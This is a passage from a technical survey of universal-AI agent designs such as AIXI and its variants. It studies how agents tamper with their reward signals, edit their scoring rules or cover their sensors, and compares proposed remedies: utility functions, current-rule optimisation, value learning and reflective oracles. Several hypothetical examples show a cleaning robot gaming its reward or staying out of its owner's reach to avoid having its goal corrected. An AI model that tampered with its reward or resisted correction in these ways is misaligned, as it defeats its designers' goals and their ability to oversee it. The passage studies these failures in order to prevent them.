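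This definition also excludes side effects. If the winning machine accidentally overwrites its reward cell while saving a game, it has not done so to gain utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a similar condition for intention, under which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve utility. Majha and colleagues say they are mainly interested in intentional wireheading, but they also treat any action on a node other than the state as wireheading. A robot that wipes its camera lens would therefore count. They acknowledge that their definition may include some desirable changes, such as improvements to how an agent observes.

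### Different meanings of "wireheading"

Majha and colleagues use "wireheading" to mean that an agent corrupts its own internal structure to get the maximum reward without achieving the designer's goal. Their definition covers all six targets, including beliefs. But Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on self-modification, use the word for interference with evidence or reward that comes from the environment, and state that this is not self-modification. In their usage, a chess agent that makes its sensors report victories is wireheading, while one that replaces its utility function with a constant 1 is modifying itself.

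A reader who used "wireheading" for both could easily think their theorem about realistic agents covers changes to percepts, which it doesn't. Aslanides's labels could cause the same confusion, because he calls the blue tile a "self-modification" tile although it changes only the agent's sensors.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mostly avoid the word "wireheading". They write of *reward tampering*, which they divide into tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input. They exclude cases like the boat that circled for points. Majha and colleagues make a similar division. They conjecture that an agent's goals can conflict with its designer's in only two ways, through wireheading or through *specification gaming*, their term for exploiting badly chosen rules.

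Gaming and tampering overlap. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues classify tampering with the input as a special case of gaming, because the agent feeds false input to a rule that still works as written. If a cleaning robot holds a picture of a tidy room in front of its camera, the camera still correctly shows whatever is in front of it. The robot has changed how the camera's image relates to the dirt on the floor, which counts as tampering only if somebody has decided that the camera is supposed to show the floor.

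## Replacing the reward signal with a utility function

AIXI tampers with its reward because the square brackets in its equation contain only rewards. One remedy keeps AIXI's way of learning and planning but puts something else in the brackets. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, proposed a utility function *u* that scores the complete history. If the environment sends only observations, the rule becomes

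$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\,u(a_1o_1\ldots a_mo_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1\ldots o_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The original AIXI is the special case in which the observations include rewards and *u* is their sum. In every other case, the designers have to decide what *u* should depend on.

Suppose a cleaning robot has a camera that films the floor, and its computer stores a scoring rule that turns each image into a number, the share of the floor that looks clean. The robot can clean, tape a photograph of a cleaner floor over the camera, or edit the rule so that every image scores 1:

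| Plan | Floor that is clean | Floor that looks clean to the camera | Reward received per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Cover the camera | 20% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Edit the scoring rule | 20% | 20% | 1 |

AIXI edits the rule if it has learned that the edit works. If *u* instead applies the original scoring rule to the images in the history, editing is worth only 0.2 per step, but covering the camera is still worth 0.9. Mennen (2012) notes in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* that a utility function over histories depends on what the agent sees, not on what happens outside it.

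The history also contains the agent's actions, so *u* could give a score of 0 to any history in which the robot tapes something over its camera. Everitt and colleagues show in their paper on reward tampering that if a deterministic policy reliably does the task, some function of the history rewards only that policy. In one of their grids, the function gives a reward only if the agent steps up once and right once, then stops. But anyone who could write such a function could program the route directly. A useful function has to identify when the floor is clean without specifying how the robot should clean it.

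### Which utility functions AIXI can maximise

Some utility functions leave AIXI without a best policy. Heinisch points out that expected utility is always finite if the agent has a fixed last step and finitely many possible percepts. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that if the agent lives forever, then under some further assumptions an unbounded utility function makes the expected utility of every policy undefined.

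In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be *continuous*, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility, however they continue. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, but a function that returns 1 if the robot ever cleans the floor and 0 otherwise is not, because both values remain possible after any number of steps without cleaning. A continuous function is also bounded in this setting, so de Blanc's problem cannot arise. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists when the utility function is continuous.

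They also need a way to value histories that may end. Some of AIXI's hypotheses leave part of the probability unassigned, which one can interpret as death or as ignorance. If it means death, the designers give every finite history a utility of its own, and the value of a policy is

$$V=\sum_{h\ \text{finite}}P(h)\,u(h)+\int_{\text{endless }h}u(h)\,dP(h)$$

where *P*(*h*) in the sum is the probability that the agent's life ends exactly after *h*. This gives designers a choice that the sum of rewards does not. They could, for example, give extra utility to histories that end with a clean floor, so that the robot would care about the state in which it leaves the room.

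If the missing probability means ignorance, the agent's beliefs correspond to a whole set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing part. Wyeth and Hutter then value a policy by the lowest expected utility in that set:

$$V=\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_p[u]$$

The agent picks the policy with the best worst case. This version is easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if *u* is continuous and never negative, and both *u* and the agent's beliefs are lower semicomputable, then the value of the best policy is lower semicomputable too. Suppose a program estimating this value has not yet determined where 10% of the probability belongs. It counts that 10% at the lowest possible utility, so further computation can only raise the estimate. Under the death interpretation, it would count the 10% as lives that have ended. If rewards can be negative, further computation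 might show that the agent lives on and loses reward, which would lower the estimate. The theorem therefore fails in general under the death interpretation when rewards can be negative.

The new theorem has little practical benefit. Leike and Hutter's proof that a relaxed AIXI is limit computable needs only a weaker property, so the theorem doesn't directly improve that result. The theorem can help to show that AIXI*tl* converges to AIXI, depending on how strong a proof system AIXI*tl* uses. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify planning for the worst. One could instead ignore the hypotheses that have stopped predicting and rescale the rest.

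### Judging the future by the present rule

These theorems allow both a utility function that counts clean floors and one that counts clean-looking images, so they do not rule out tampering. Everitt and colleagues propose separate remedies for an edited scoring rule and a covered camera.

Their remedy for the first is *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea they trace to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Let *S*ₜ be the state at step *t* and Θₜ the scoring rule stored in the computer at that time. At step *k*, the two kinds of agent maximise the expected values of

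$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)}_{\text{ordinary agent}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)}_{\text{current-rule agent}}$$

Only the second agent scores every future state with its present rule, Θₖ. It might do better with a different rule, but no action can change its present one.

The agent must be able to apply the reward rule to futures it only imagines. AIXI can't do this because the rule is part of its environment, and it learns about the rule only from the rewards it receives. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this ability *query access* in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They tested it on a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which the agent can change the reward function by pushing a word. An ordinary learner soon pushed the word and collected rocks. The current-rule agent left the word alone, received less reward,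 and did much better at collecting diamonds. It learned separate estimates of how many rocks and diamonds its actions would collect, and used the estimate that matched the current rule.

The guarantee holds only under conditions that designers could easily overlook. The rule must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If a second robot reads the cleaning robot's rule and shares its charger only with robots whose rule rewards sharing, the cleaning robot could gain by editing its rule, even judged by its current rule. In some designs, the robot could also gain by editing the rule to see how its owner reacts, if the reaction revealed something useful about the world.

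Even if these conditions hold, a robot that judges future camera images by its current rule will cover its camera with the photograph, because the rule gives the photograph a score of 0.9 and the images the robot would get by cleaning a score of 0.8.

### Scoring the world model

*Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that the agent first infer from its history how the environment works, then compute utility from the environment's hidden state. Hibbard's agent picks the single most probable program for its history *h*:

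$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that program *q* produces the observations in *h*, given the actions. The program also has internal states, such as a variable for the dirt on the floor. If *z* is a possible sequence of these states, the utility of the history is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,\lambda(h))\,u_\lambda(h,z)$$

The cleaning robot would calculate utility from the dirt variable, not the image. Its model predicts that covering the camera with a photograph would leave the floor 20% clean, so that action is worth 0.2, while cleaning is worth 0.8. Editing the utility function is also worth 0.2, as long as the robot judges the edit by its present utility function.

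Hibbard shows with two small examples that such an agent also has a reason to keep its sensors working. In one, the environment contains a bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random new one. The agent earns 1 each time it predicts the next value correctly. With a working sensor, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it replaces the sensor's reading with one of its own, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5.

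This reason to keep observing disappears if the environment is completely predictable, because an agent that has learned the model no longer needs observations. A robot that knew exactly where every speck of dust would land could cover its camera without loss, but it would still have to clean. Hibbard gives examples but does not prove the claim for all agents of this kind. The agent must also first learn a model under a separate training goal, because the final utility function is defined in terms of that model.

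As Majha and colleagues pointed out, an agent that scores its beliefs might overwrite them. Everitt and colleagues apply the current-rule idea here too, by having the agent evaluate future events with its present world model. Installing a model that always reports a clean floor then brings no benefit. This works only if the scoring function interprets the beliefs correctly. If it scores some unusual belief as if it meant "the floor is clean", the robot may look for ways to acquire that belief.

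### Learning what the owner wants

Hibbard's agent learns how the world works but not what it should value. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, lets the agent learn this as well. The agent starts with many possible utility functions and a rule *P*(*u* | *h*) that gives the probability of each after any history. The value of an action is

$$V(a)=\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

The inner sum uses the probabilities the agent would have at the *end* of the history. *Value learners and wireheading* explains why with the example of a delivery drone that doesn't know its customer's location. The cleaning robot has the same problem if its owner is equally likely to want the kitchen or the bedroom cleaned. Cleaning the right room is worth 1, and asking subtracts 0.1. If the robot uses its present beliefs, cleaning either room is worth 0.5 whatever the owner answers, so asking first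 lowers the total to 0.4. Asking first is worth 0.9 if the robot uses the beliefs it will have after the answer.

Judging outcomes by future beliefs seems to encourage tampering. Heinisch found that an agent that judges everything by the utility function it will have at the end changes that function whenever it can. Dewey's agent differs because *P*(*u* | *h*) is a fixed mathematical rule rather than a file in memory. If the robot overwrites its stored scoring rule, the change need not count under *P*(*u* | *h*) as evidence that the owner likes dirt.

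But *Value learners and wireheading* points out that a fixed rule also makes the learning partly an illusion. The agent behaves exactly like one that had the single utility function over histories $\bar u(h)=\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$ from the start. If the rule treats anything the owner says as true, the robot may get more utility by controlling what the owner says. The post suggests testing a design by asking whether the agent would press a magic button that rewrites human brains. If it would, the design has a problem, even if the agent is only sorting pictures.

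In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) examines when an agent's current values make it unwilling to learn new ones or inclined to manipulate the learning process. He also describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem.

### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter apply value learning to rewards. In *value reinforcement learning*, a hidden utility function determines the true reward, as in the corrupted-channel model described earlier, and the agent treats the reward it receives as evidence about that function. The agent has two sets of beliefs. *B* predicts which state *s* an action will lead to and which reward *r* will arrive there. *C* gives the probability of each possible utility function. For each state and reward that *B* predicts, the agent works out the utility it would then expect, and it averages the results:

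$$V(a)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,r)\sim B(\cdot\mid a)}\Big[\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)\Big]$$

This formula alone does not prevent tampering. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that its owner wants a clean floor, which would make a clean floor worth 1 and a dirty one 0. It assigns the other 10% to the possibility that the owner wants the floor left alone, which would reverse these values. It takes one action and receives one reward.

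If the agent cleans the floor, it expects a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, in which case it would conclude that the owner wanted a clean floor and that the state is worth 1. With probability 0.1 it gets a 0 and concludes that it did the wrong thing, so cleaning has an expected value of 0.9. If it leaves the floor dirty and fixes the reward at 1, by covering the camera or editing the rule, it will take the 1 as proof that the owner wanted the floor left alone, so tampering has an expected value of 1.

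Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent always values every action just as a reward maximiser does. After a reward of *r* in state *s*, only utility functions with *u*(*s*) = *r* remain possible, so the expected utility is exactly *r*.

They then forbid some actions. An action is *consistency-preserving* if, in every state *s* it might lead to and for every reward *r*,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s).$$

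An action is allowed only if the agent's prediction of the reward matches the prediction implied by its beliefs about the owner's wishes. Cleaning is allowed because both predictions put the probability of a reward of 1 at 0.9. Tampering is ruled out because the robot is certain it would receive a 1, while its beliefs about the owner imply only a 0.1 probability of a 1 for a dirty floor.

For the actions that remain, the value simplifies to

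$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The formula no longer includes the received reward, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, because the constraint only prevents an action from shifting the agent's beliefs *on average*. Similarly, you learn whether a fridge contains milk by looking inside, not by deciding to open it.

The designers don't have to list every way of tampering, but they need a starting belief *C* that matches *B* wherever the sensors work. In a test with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, Everitt and Hutter extracted *C* from just two states that they knew to be free of tampering. The reward maximiser always chose a state with a falsified reward of 3, the maximum. Under most settings, the constraint restricted the other agent to states with a working reward signal.

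The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer lifetimes as an open problem. The result also depends on which utility functions the agent considers possible. One candidate is that the owner wants the received reward to be high. Like the proximal model in the magic box example, this candidate fits every reward the robot could get, tampered or not. An agent that gives it enough weight would tamper. Everitt and Hutter can exclude it by allowing only functions that ignore the state of the sensors, but it is unclear how to do that when nobody can interpret the agent's representation of the world.

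### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Everitt and colleagues describe two other ways to stop an agent from steering what it learns about its goal. In *direct learning*, the agent maximises the reward function its owner intends and uses the owner's statements only as evidence about it. In the *counterfactual* design, the agent maximises

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$$

where $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the rule the owner would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. For example, the cleaning robot could ask what its owner would have said if it had simply waited by the door. Shouting at the owner until they call the floor clean doesn't change the answer.

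Both agents may still seek more information in unwelcome ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the owner. They also decide only which rule to apply. If that rule scores camera images, the robot will still cover its camera, so both designs need a rule that scores the state of the floor instead.

| Design | What the robot does | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Edits the rule | Whether it has learned that the edit works |
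| Current rule, applied to images | Covers the camera | Whether it can run the rule on imagined images |
| Hibbard's model-based utility | Cleans | Whether its model contains the floor and the utility function finds it |
| Dewey's value learner | Cleans, if tampering brings no gain | The designers' choice of *P*(*u* \| *h*) and of the possible utility functions |
| Value reinforcement learning, unconstrained | Tampers, like AIXI | Nothing further, since its values equal AIXI's |
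| Value reinforcement learning, consistency-preserving | Cleans | Whether *C* matches undisturbed rewards and excludes functions that favour tampering |
| Direct or counterfactual learning | Cleans, if the rule scores the floor itself | Whether it correctly infers what the owner wants or would have wanted |

### Somebody still has to define the goal

Heinisch calls specifying a utility function a strictly harder problem than giving rewards, because a person can reward a robot for cleaning a floor without being able to define a clean floor. Any reward scheme can be written as a utility function, but the designers must know the function before the agent starts.

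Value learning was meant to avoid this. Designers no longer have to write down the final goal, but they must state how evidence bears on it. A robot can check its predictions about dust against later images, but it never observes the true utility of a floor, so experience cannot correct a wrong assumption about how the owner's words relate to the owner's wishes. One proposal is to assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want. Everitt and colleagues object that this assumption doesn't describe evidence the agent has tampered with.

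The counterfactual design partly answers this objection. By observing owners, the robot can learn what an owner would say to a robot waiting by the door, since this is an ordinary question of cause and effect. The designers then only have to choose the harmless policy, which is much easier than describing human values. But the agent's goal will be no better than the instructions people give under that policy, and working out those instructions can take a lot of computation.

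### Finding the floor in a learned model

Hibbard's utility function has to refer to objects in a model that doesn't exist yet when the designers write the function. In his examples, the function searches for a variable that matches a short description, such as "the environment variable that is not observed". He acknowledges that the description may match no variable or several.

AIXI's search for short programs makes this harder, because it favours programs that predict the camera's images, and these need not divide the world into floors and dirt. One might track individual particles, while another might compress patterns of pixels and contain nothing that corresponds to a floor. Hibbard chooses a single best program, so the description has to match only one model at a time, but new evidence can replace that model with one organised differently. *The Pointers Problem* argues that the conceptual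 difficulty lies here, because people's values concern hidden variables in their own models of the world, and a designer has to connect those variables with something in the machine's model.

Hibbard replies that designers of real machines know a good deal about the physical world. They could identify a person by name, description and photographs, and if nothing matches, the agent could keep learning until it finds a match. Hibbard later adds that people naturally express what they want in terms of what they know about the agent's surroundings. He accepts that the approach won't work in arbitrary environments, the kind AIXI was designed for.

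Better recognition would not solve every case. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent the task's progress only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. If dirt under a wardrobe never affects anything the robot could see, the model can leave the dirt out, and then no description could be used to locate it in the model.

### Correcting the goal later

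A realistic agent resists attempts to correct its utility function. Suppose the owner is about to replace the robot's cleaning rule with one that rewards silence. After the change, the robot would stand still, and only 20% of the floor would be clean. If it instead stayed out of the owner's reach, it could keep its present rule, though only 70% of the floor would be clean.

| Robot | Value of letting the owner change the rule | Value of staying out of reach |
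|---|---|---|
| Foresees that it will follow the new rule | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Plans as if it will go on following the present rule | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The robot in the first row is a realistic agent, and it avoids its owner. The robot in the second row plans like the ignorant agent, and here that mistake leaves it willing to be corrected. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a choice for the designer that depends on whether protecting the rule from accidents matters more than letting the owner change it.

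A correctable robot of this kind pursues only its current goal. It might throw away papers because they count as litter under its current rule, even though the owner was about to ask for them. A value learner that expects new instructions has a reason to keep the papers, but it may ignore a real correction if it considers the correction uninformative.

Approximation brings the problem back for value learners too. *Value learners and wireheading* considers a value learner that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. If that number is ten, the agent cares only about the next ten steps, so it would want to look nine steps ahead at the next step, eight at the one after, and so on. It would modify itself to do so if it could, because its later selves would otherwise sacrifice some of the value in those ten steps for later steps that it doesn't value now.

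Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The robot would learn what its owner wants, but plan as if its way of learning will never change. It would keep the papers in case the owner needs them, and it would have no reason to stop the owner from replacing a faulty learning process with one that follows the latest instruction. The researchers leave developing a practical algorithm and testing it where tampering is possible for later work.

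## Versions of AIXI that include themselves in the world

Giving an agent a utility function changes what it values but leaves it outside its environment. Other researchers have mostly kept the reward and changed the boundary between agent and environment. Their proposals range from the mildest, in which AIXI predicts its own actions, to the most radical, in which the agent is a string of bits that the environment runs and can overwrite.

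### Predicting its own actions

AIXI's equation assumes that the agent will make the best choice at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define, replaces this assumption with a forecast. The agent has a mixture ξ over environments, as AIXI does, and a second mixture ζ (the Greek letter zeta) over the policies it might itself be following. After a history *h*, it chooses

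$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where *Q* is the expected discounted reward from taking action *a* now and then behaving as ζ predicts.

For each legal move, a chess program built this way estimates how well it would do if it then kept playing as it has so far, and it picks the move with the highest estimate, without searching to the end of the game. That move is often slightly better than its usual play, and it becomes new evidence about how the program plays. MuZero, a program that learned chess and Go, similarly searches for good moves and trains a neural network to predict what the search will find. Catt and colleagues wanted a theory of why such methods work. They also compared rough approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

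Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually earns as much expected reward as AIXI if two conditions hold. First, the policies the agent considers possible must include its own. The second condition, which they call "sensible off-policy", limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible play after actions it doesn't normally take. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average shortfall after the worst available action must be less than about 1.11 times the shortfall after the agent's own actions.

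Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the condition on unusual actions essentially assumes the conclusion. His counterexample is an agent that wants to reach another island and swims well, but could also choose to sink once in the water. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step for staying ashore, 1 for being on the other island and 0 for drowning, and that the swim takes negligible time. AIXI jumps in because it assumes it will then swim. Self-AIXI jumps in only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to swim. Otherwise it stays ashore and never finds out that it would have swum.

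The condition that the agent's policy be in its own class is also hard to meet, because adding the policy to the class changes ζ, which changes the agent's choices and therefore its policy. Catt and colleagues left open which interesting classes satisfy the condition.

Self-AIXI weakens only one part of the agent-environment boundary. It updates its beliefs about its policy and its environment separately, so it still does not treat its own actions as evidence about the world. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it would defect against an exact copy of itself, as AIXI would.

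### One distribution for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI drops this independence. It applies Solomonoff's predictor to the complete history of actions and percepts, so each hypothesis has to predict both. A hypothesis gains weight when it predicts either well, which makes the agent's own actions evidence about its world. When planning, joint AIXI still assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step.

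Joint AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, so it gives zero probability to the true source of half the sequence it has to predict, its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything useful about these actions, so they studied the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

In Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number back as its reward. AIXI learns this rule because one of its hypotheses is a program that copies the action. The probability that AIXI's mixture gives to the percepts so far can never fall below that program's fixed weight. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some series of actions, the corresponding probability for joint AIXI falls to zero. They rely on a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, which shows that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence repeats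 the one before it.

The adversary needs access to the predictor because, as Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, the construction uses the predictor's own probabilities to choose each free bit (here, each action). A hypothesis in joint AIXI's class cannot just copy the action, because it also has to predict the actions. To be sure of keeping up with the whole mixture, it would have to predict them as well as the mixture does, but no hypothesis in the class can compute the mixture's predictions.

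This failure might never occur in practice. The adversary's series cannot be computable, because if it were, a single program would produce the whole history and Solomonoff's convergence theorem would apply. Joint AIXI chooses its actions to earn reward, not to defeat its own predictions. If it settled on always sending 1, which is the best action here, its history would become an endless row of ones, which it would soon predict almost perfectly. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

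Solomonoff's predictor leaves some probability unassigned, and *normalisation* rescales the assigned probabilities at each step so that they sum to one. For example, probabilities of 0.45 for a 1 and 0.05 for a 0 become 0.9 and 0.1. Wyeth and Hutter also show that, with this change, the agent's predictions of the next percept converge to the truth in any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps sending percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions. AIXI's own guarantee limits the total error and also covers environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that their result extends to those environments, but they leave the question open.

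### An oracle for questions about itself

Self-AIXI needs a class of policies that includes its own, and joint AIXI needs a class of histories that includes the ones it produces. Giving the hypotheses more computing power doesn't help by itself. If they could use a device that determines whether ordinary programs ever stop, the ideal predictor for them would need a more powerful one. Kusum notes that the same problem arises at the next level.

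Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) found a way around this in *Reflective Oracles*. A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that programs can query about the output of any program, including programs that use the same oracle. Each query specifies a program, a history and a probability threshold, such as "Given this history, is this program more than 50% likely to output a 1?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

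The random answers prevent a contradiction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that asks the oracle which of two outputs it is more likely to produce, and produces the other. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers at random with equal chances, the program produces each output half the time. The probability of each output is then exactly at the threshold, where a random answer is correct.

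A program can also estimate a probability by querying the oracle about a series of thresholds. Ten queries that each halve the range locate the probability to within a thousandth. If a program might run forever without producing an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to possible outputs, so the probabilities always sum to one.

Researchers at MIRI used this oracle in 2015 to build *reflective AIXI*. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward and chooses at random between actions that tie. Its hypotheses are programs that can query the oracle. The agent is itself such a program, so an environment in its hypothesis class can contain other agents of the same kind.

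The game of matching pennies shows why this is useful. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. A player that could predict the other would win every round, so each has to model an opponent that is modelling it. Wyeth and colleagues study players that know the rules of a repeated game and consider every policy that a program can compute with the oracle. They prove that these players eventually play close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In matching pennies, players that care mostly about the current round end up showing each side about half the time.

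Foster and Young argued in 2001 that players would almost never learn to do this if small random amounts were added to their rewards. A rational player randomises only between actions with exactly the same value, and the random amounts would break nearly every tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting does not allow arbitrary amounts of this kind. The way the oracle assigns missing probability can also make two actions exactly equal in value.

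Players that don't know the game, or even that other players exist, need to explore more than AIXI does. Wyeth and colleagues have them use Thompson sampling, which means acting for a while on a randomly chosen hypothesis. The probability that each player's policy is nearly the best reply to the other players' policies then approaches one.

Reflective AIXI may also be easier to compute than AIXI. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable, and Wyeth and colleagues extended the proof to alphabets of more than two symbols. A program can therefore approximate the agent. Mainly for this reason, Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach.

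The oracle repairs both earlier designs. It gives Self-AIXI a class of policies that contains its own, though the "sensible off-policy" condition remains unproven. It also lets a joint predictor learn the copying rule against any adversary, as Kusum proves by constructing the hypothesis that was missing before. This hypothesis uses the predictor's own probabilities for the actions and copies each action as the next percept. With the oracle, it belongs to the class. If it takes *K* bits to describe, including a fixed overhead, then

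$$\sum_t \ln\frac{1}{\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}\le K\ln 2$$

where the fraction contains the probability that the predictor gave to the percept that arrived. Whenever that probability is one half or less, the sum grows by at least ln 2, so this can happen at most *K* times, however long the agent lives. Kusum proves a similar convergence result for rules that involve chance, which settles Wyeth and Hutter's open question for the predictor with an oracle but not for the ordinary one.

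These results require every player to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues call critical. Reflective AIXI also plans as if it will make every later choice itself, so it still cannot represent a change to its own policy.

### An agent that can expect to malfunction

Self-reflective AIXI, which Wyeth proposed in 2025, combines the three ideas. Like joint AIXI, it has a single distribution over actions and percepts. It uses a reflective oracle, and it predicts its later actions as Self-AIXI does.

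This lets self-reflective AIXI learn when its actions will differ from its plans, which AIXI cannot do. Wyeth uses the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.5 per step outside. In a contaminated room it would get 0.8 if it acted as planned, but it actually gets 0.2 on average. AIXI keeps going back, each time planning to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI learns from its record how it acts in such rooms, expects 0.2, and stays outside. The gambler who drinks and then bets badly could learn to stop drinking in the same way.

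The agent still assumes that it controls its present action. If a fault always swapped left and right, an agent that wanted to go left would select "left" and go right. Wyeth and Hutter's earlier *hardened AIXI* deals with this by recalculating at every step which actions it chose in the past. It can then attribute the difference between what it chose and what it did to the environment.

An agent that can expect to malfunction can also distrust itself for no good reason. Wyeth tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI acts almost optimally in a deterministic environment if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing actions by the same rule. He later found that the proof has a gap because the agent may undervalue actions it wouldn't normally take. He now doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

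With a reflective oracle, it matters less whether the agent keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. Wyeth shows that the separate and joint distributions then differ by at most a constant factor. This holds even though separate beliefs can make a world that contains a copy of the agent vastly less probable, because one of the agent's hypotheses about its environment can be the joint predictor itself, which predicts percepts from the agent's past actions. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not.

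It is unclear what would happen if the agent read its own source code and became nearly certain of its next action. The predictor assigns every finite history a nonzero probability, so the agent would avoid the division by zero that Emmy faced when she was certain to take the five-dollar bill. Wyeth leaves open how the agent would value actions whose probability is extremely small.

### Many agents in one universe

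*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends joint prediction to groups of agents. Each agent forms beliefs about *universes*, each of which describes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents, including how they all learn. The agent can choose its actions by planning ahead or, like Self-AIXI, by improving on a forecast of its own behaviour.

Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, so it can cooperate with a copy of itself. The paper proves that a preference for short programs always creates some connection of this kind between an agent and its environment, so you can learn something about the environment from the agent's policy.

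The paper also defines two new kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each policy is the best one given the true similarities. If the agents give some weight to the actual universe in their beliefs, their behaviour converges approximately to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but convergence to an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions. The difference can matter because beliefs about untried actions may remain wrong. For example, two copies that each expect the other to defect regardless of their own action might keep defecting and never learn what happens when they cooperate.

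To make sure the actual universe has some weight, the paper constructs a *reflective universal inductor*, an alternative to the reflective oracle. This predictor can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. The paper suggests that these agents are a good theoretical model of AI systems built on language models, which also use a single model to predict both their own outputs and their inputs.

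The gain in cooperation depends on treating actions as evidence, which can mislead an agent, as in the kitten example. The agents also still have unlimited time to calculate.

### An agent made of bits in its environment

The first and most radical proposal, Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), removes the boundary in two stages. In the first stage, the environment stores the agent's program and memory. At each step the current program proposes a successor, and the environment determines which program runs next. An outside machine still does the agent's calculations instantly. Such an agent can predict that engineers will update its code, which neither AIXI nor a Gödel machine can do.

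An environment that can read an agent's program can reward different agents differently. Orseau and Ring describe how, for any agent, an environment can always give that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reinforcement learner can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run.

In the second stage, the environment also does the agent's calculations. Orseau and Ring compare it to a Turing machine with a tape for the agent, which the machine can read and write like any other tape. There are no separate actions or percepts, only the successive contents π₁, π₂, … of the agent's part of the world. The value of a sequence is

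$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where ρ gives the probability of the next contents, *u* is a utility function, and γₜ is the weight of step *t*. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value, among programs up to a fixed length. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long.

AIXI's equation has a maximum at every step, but this one has none inside the sum. The programmers make the only choice when they select the initial program π₁, and everything after that follows from the laws of the environment. If thinking takes too long or overheats the machine, ρ includes the consequences. The equation also avoids the problem of how an agent should reason about itself, because it only compares how well each initial program would do, and the best one may or may not reason about itself.

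Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a square of cells with a "heart", a pattern that earns a utility of 1 at each step it remains intact. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. Suppose the heart has a 90% chance of surviving each step with one initial program and a 99% chance with another. On average, it survives for 10 steps with the first program and 100 with the second, so the second is better if all steps count equally. The second program may have to learn about its surroundings to protect the heart this well.

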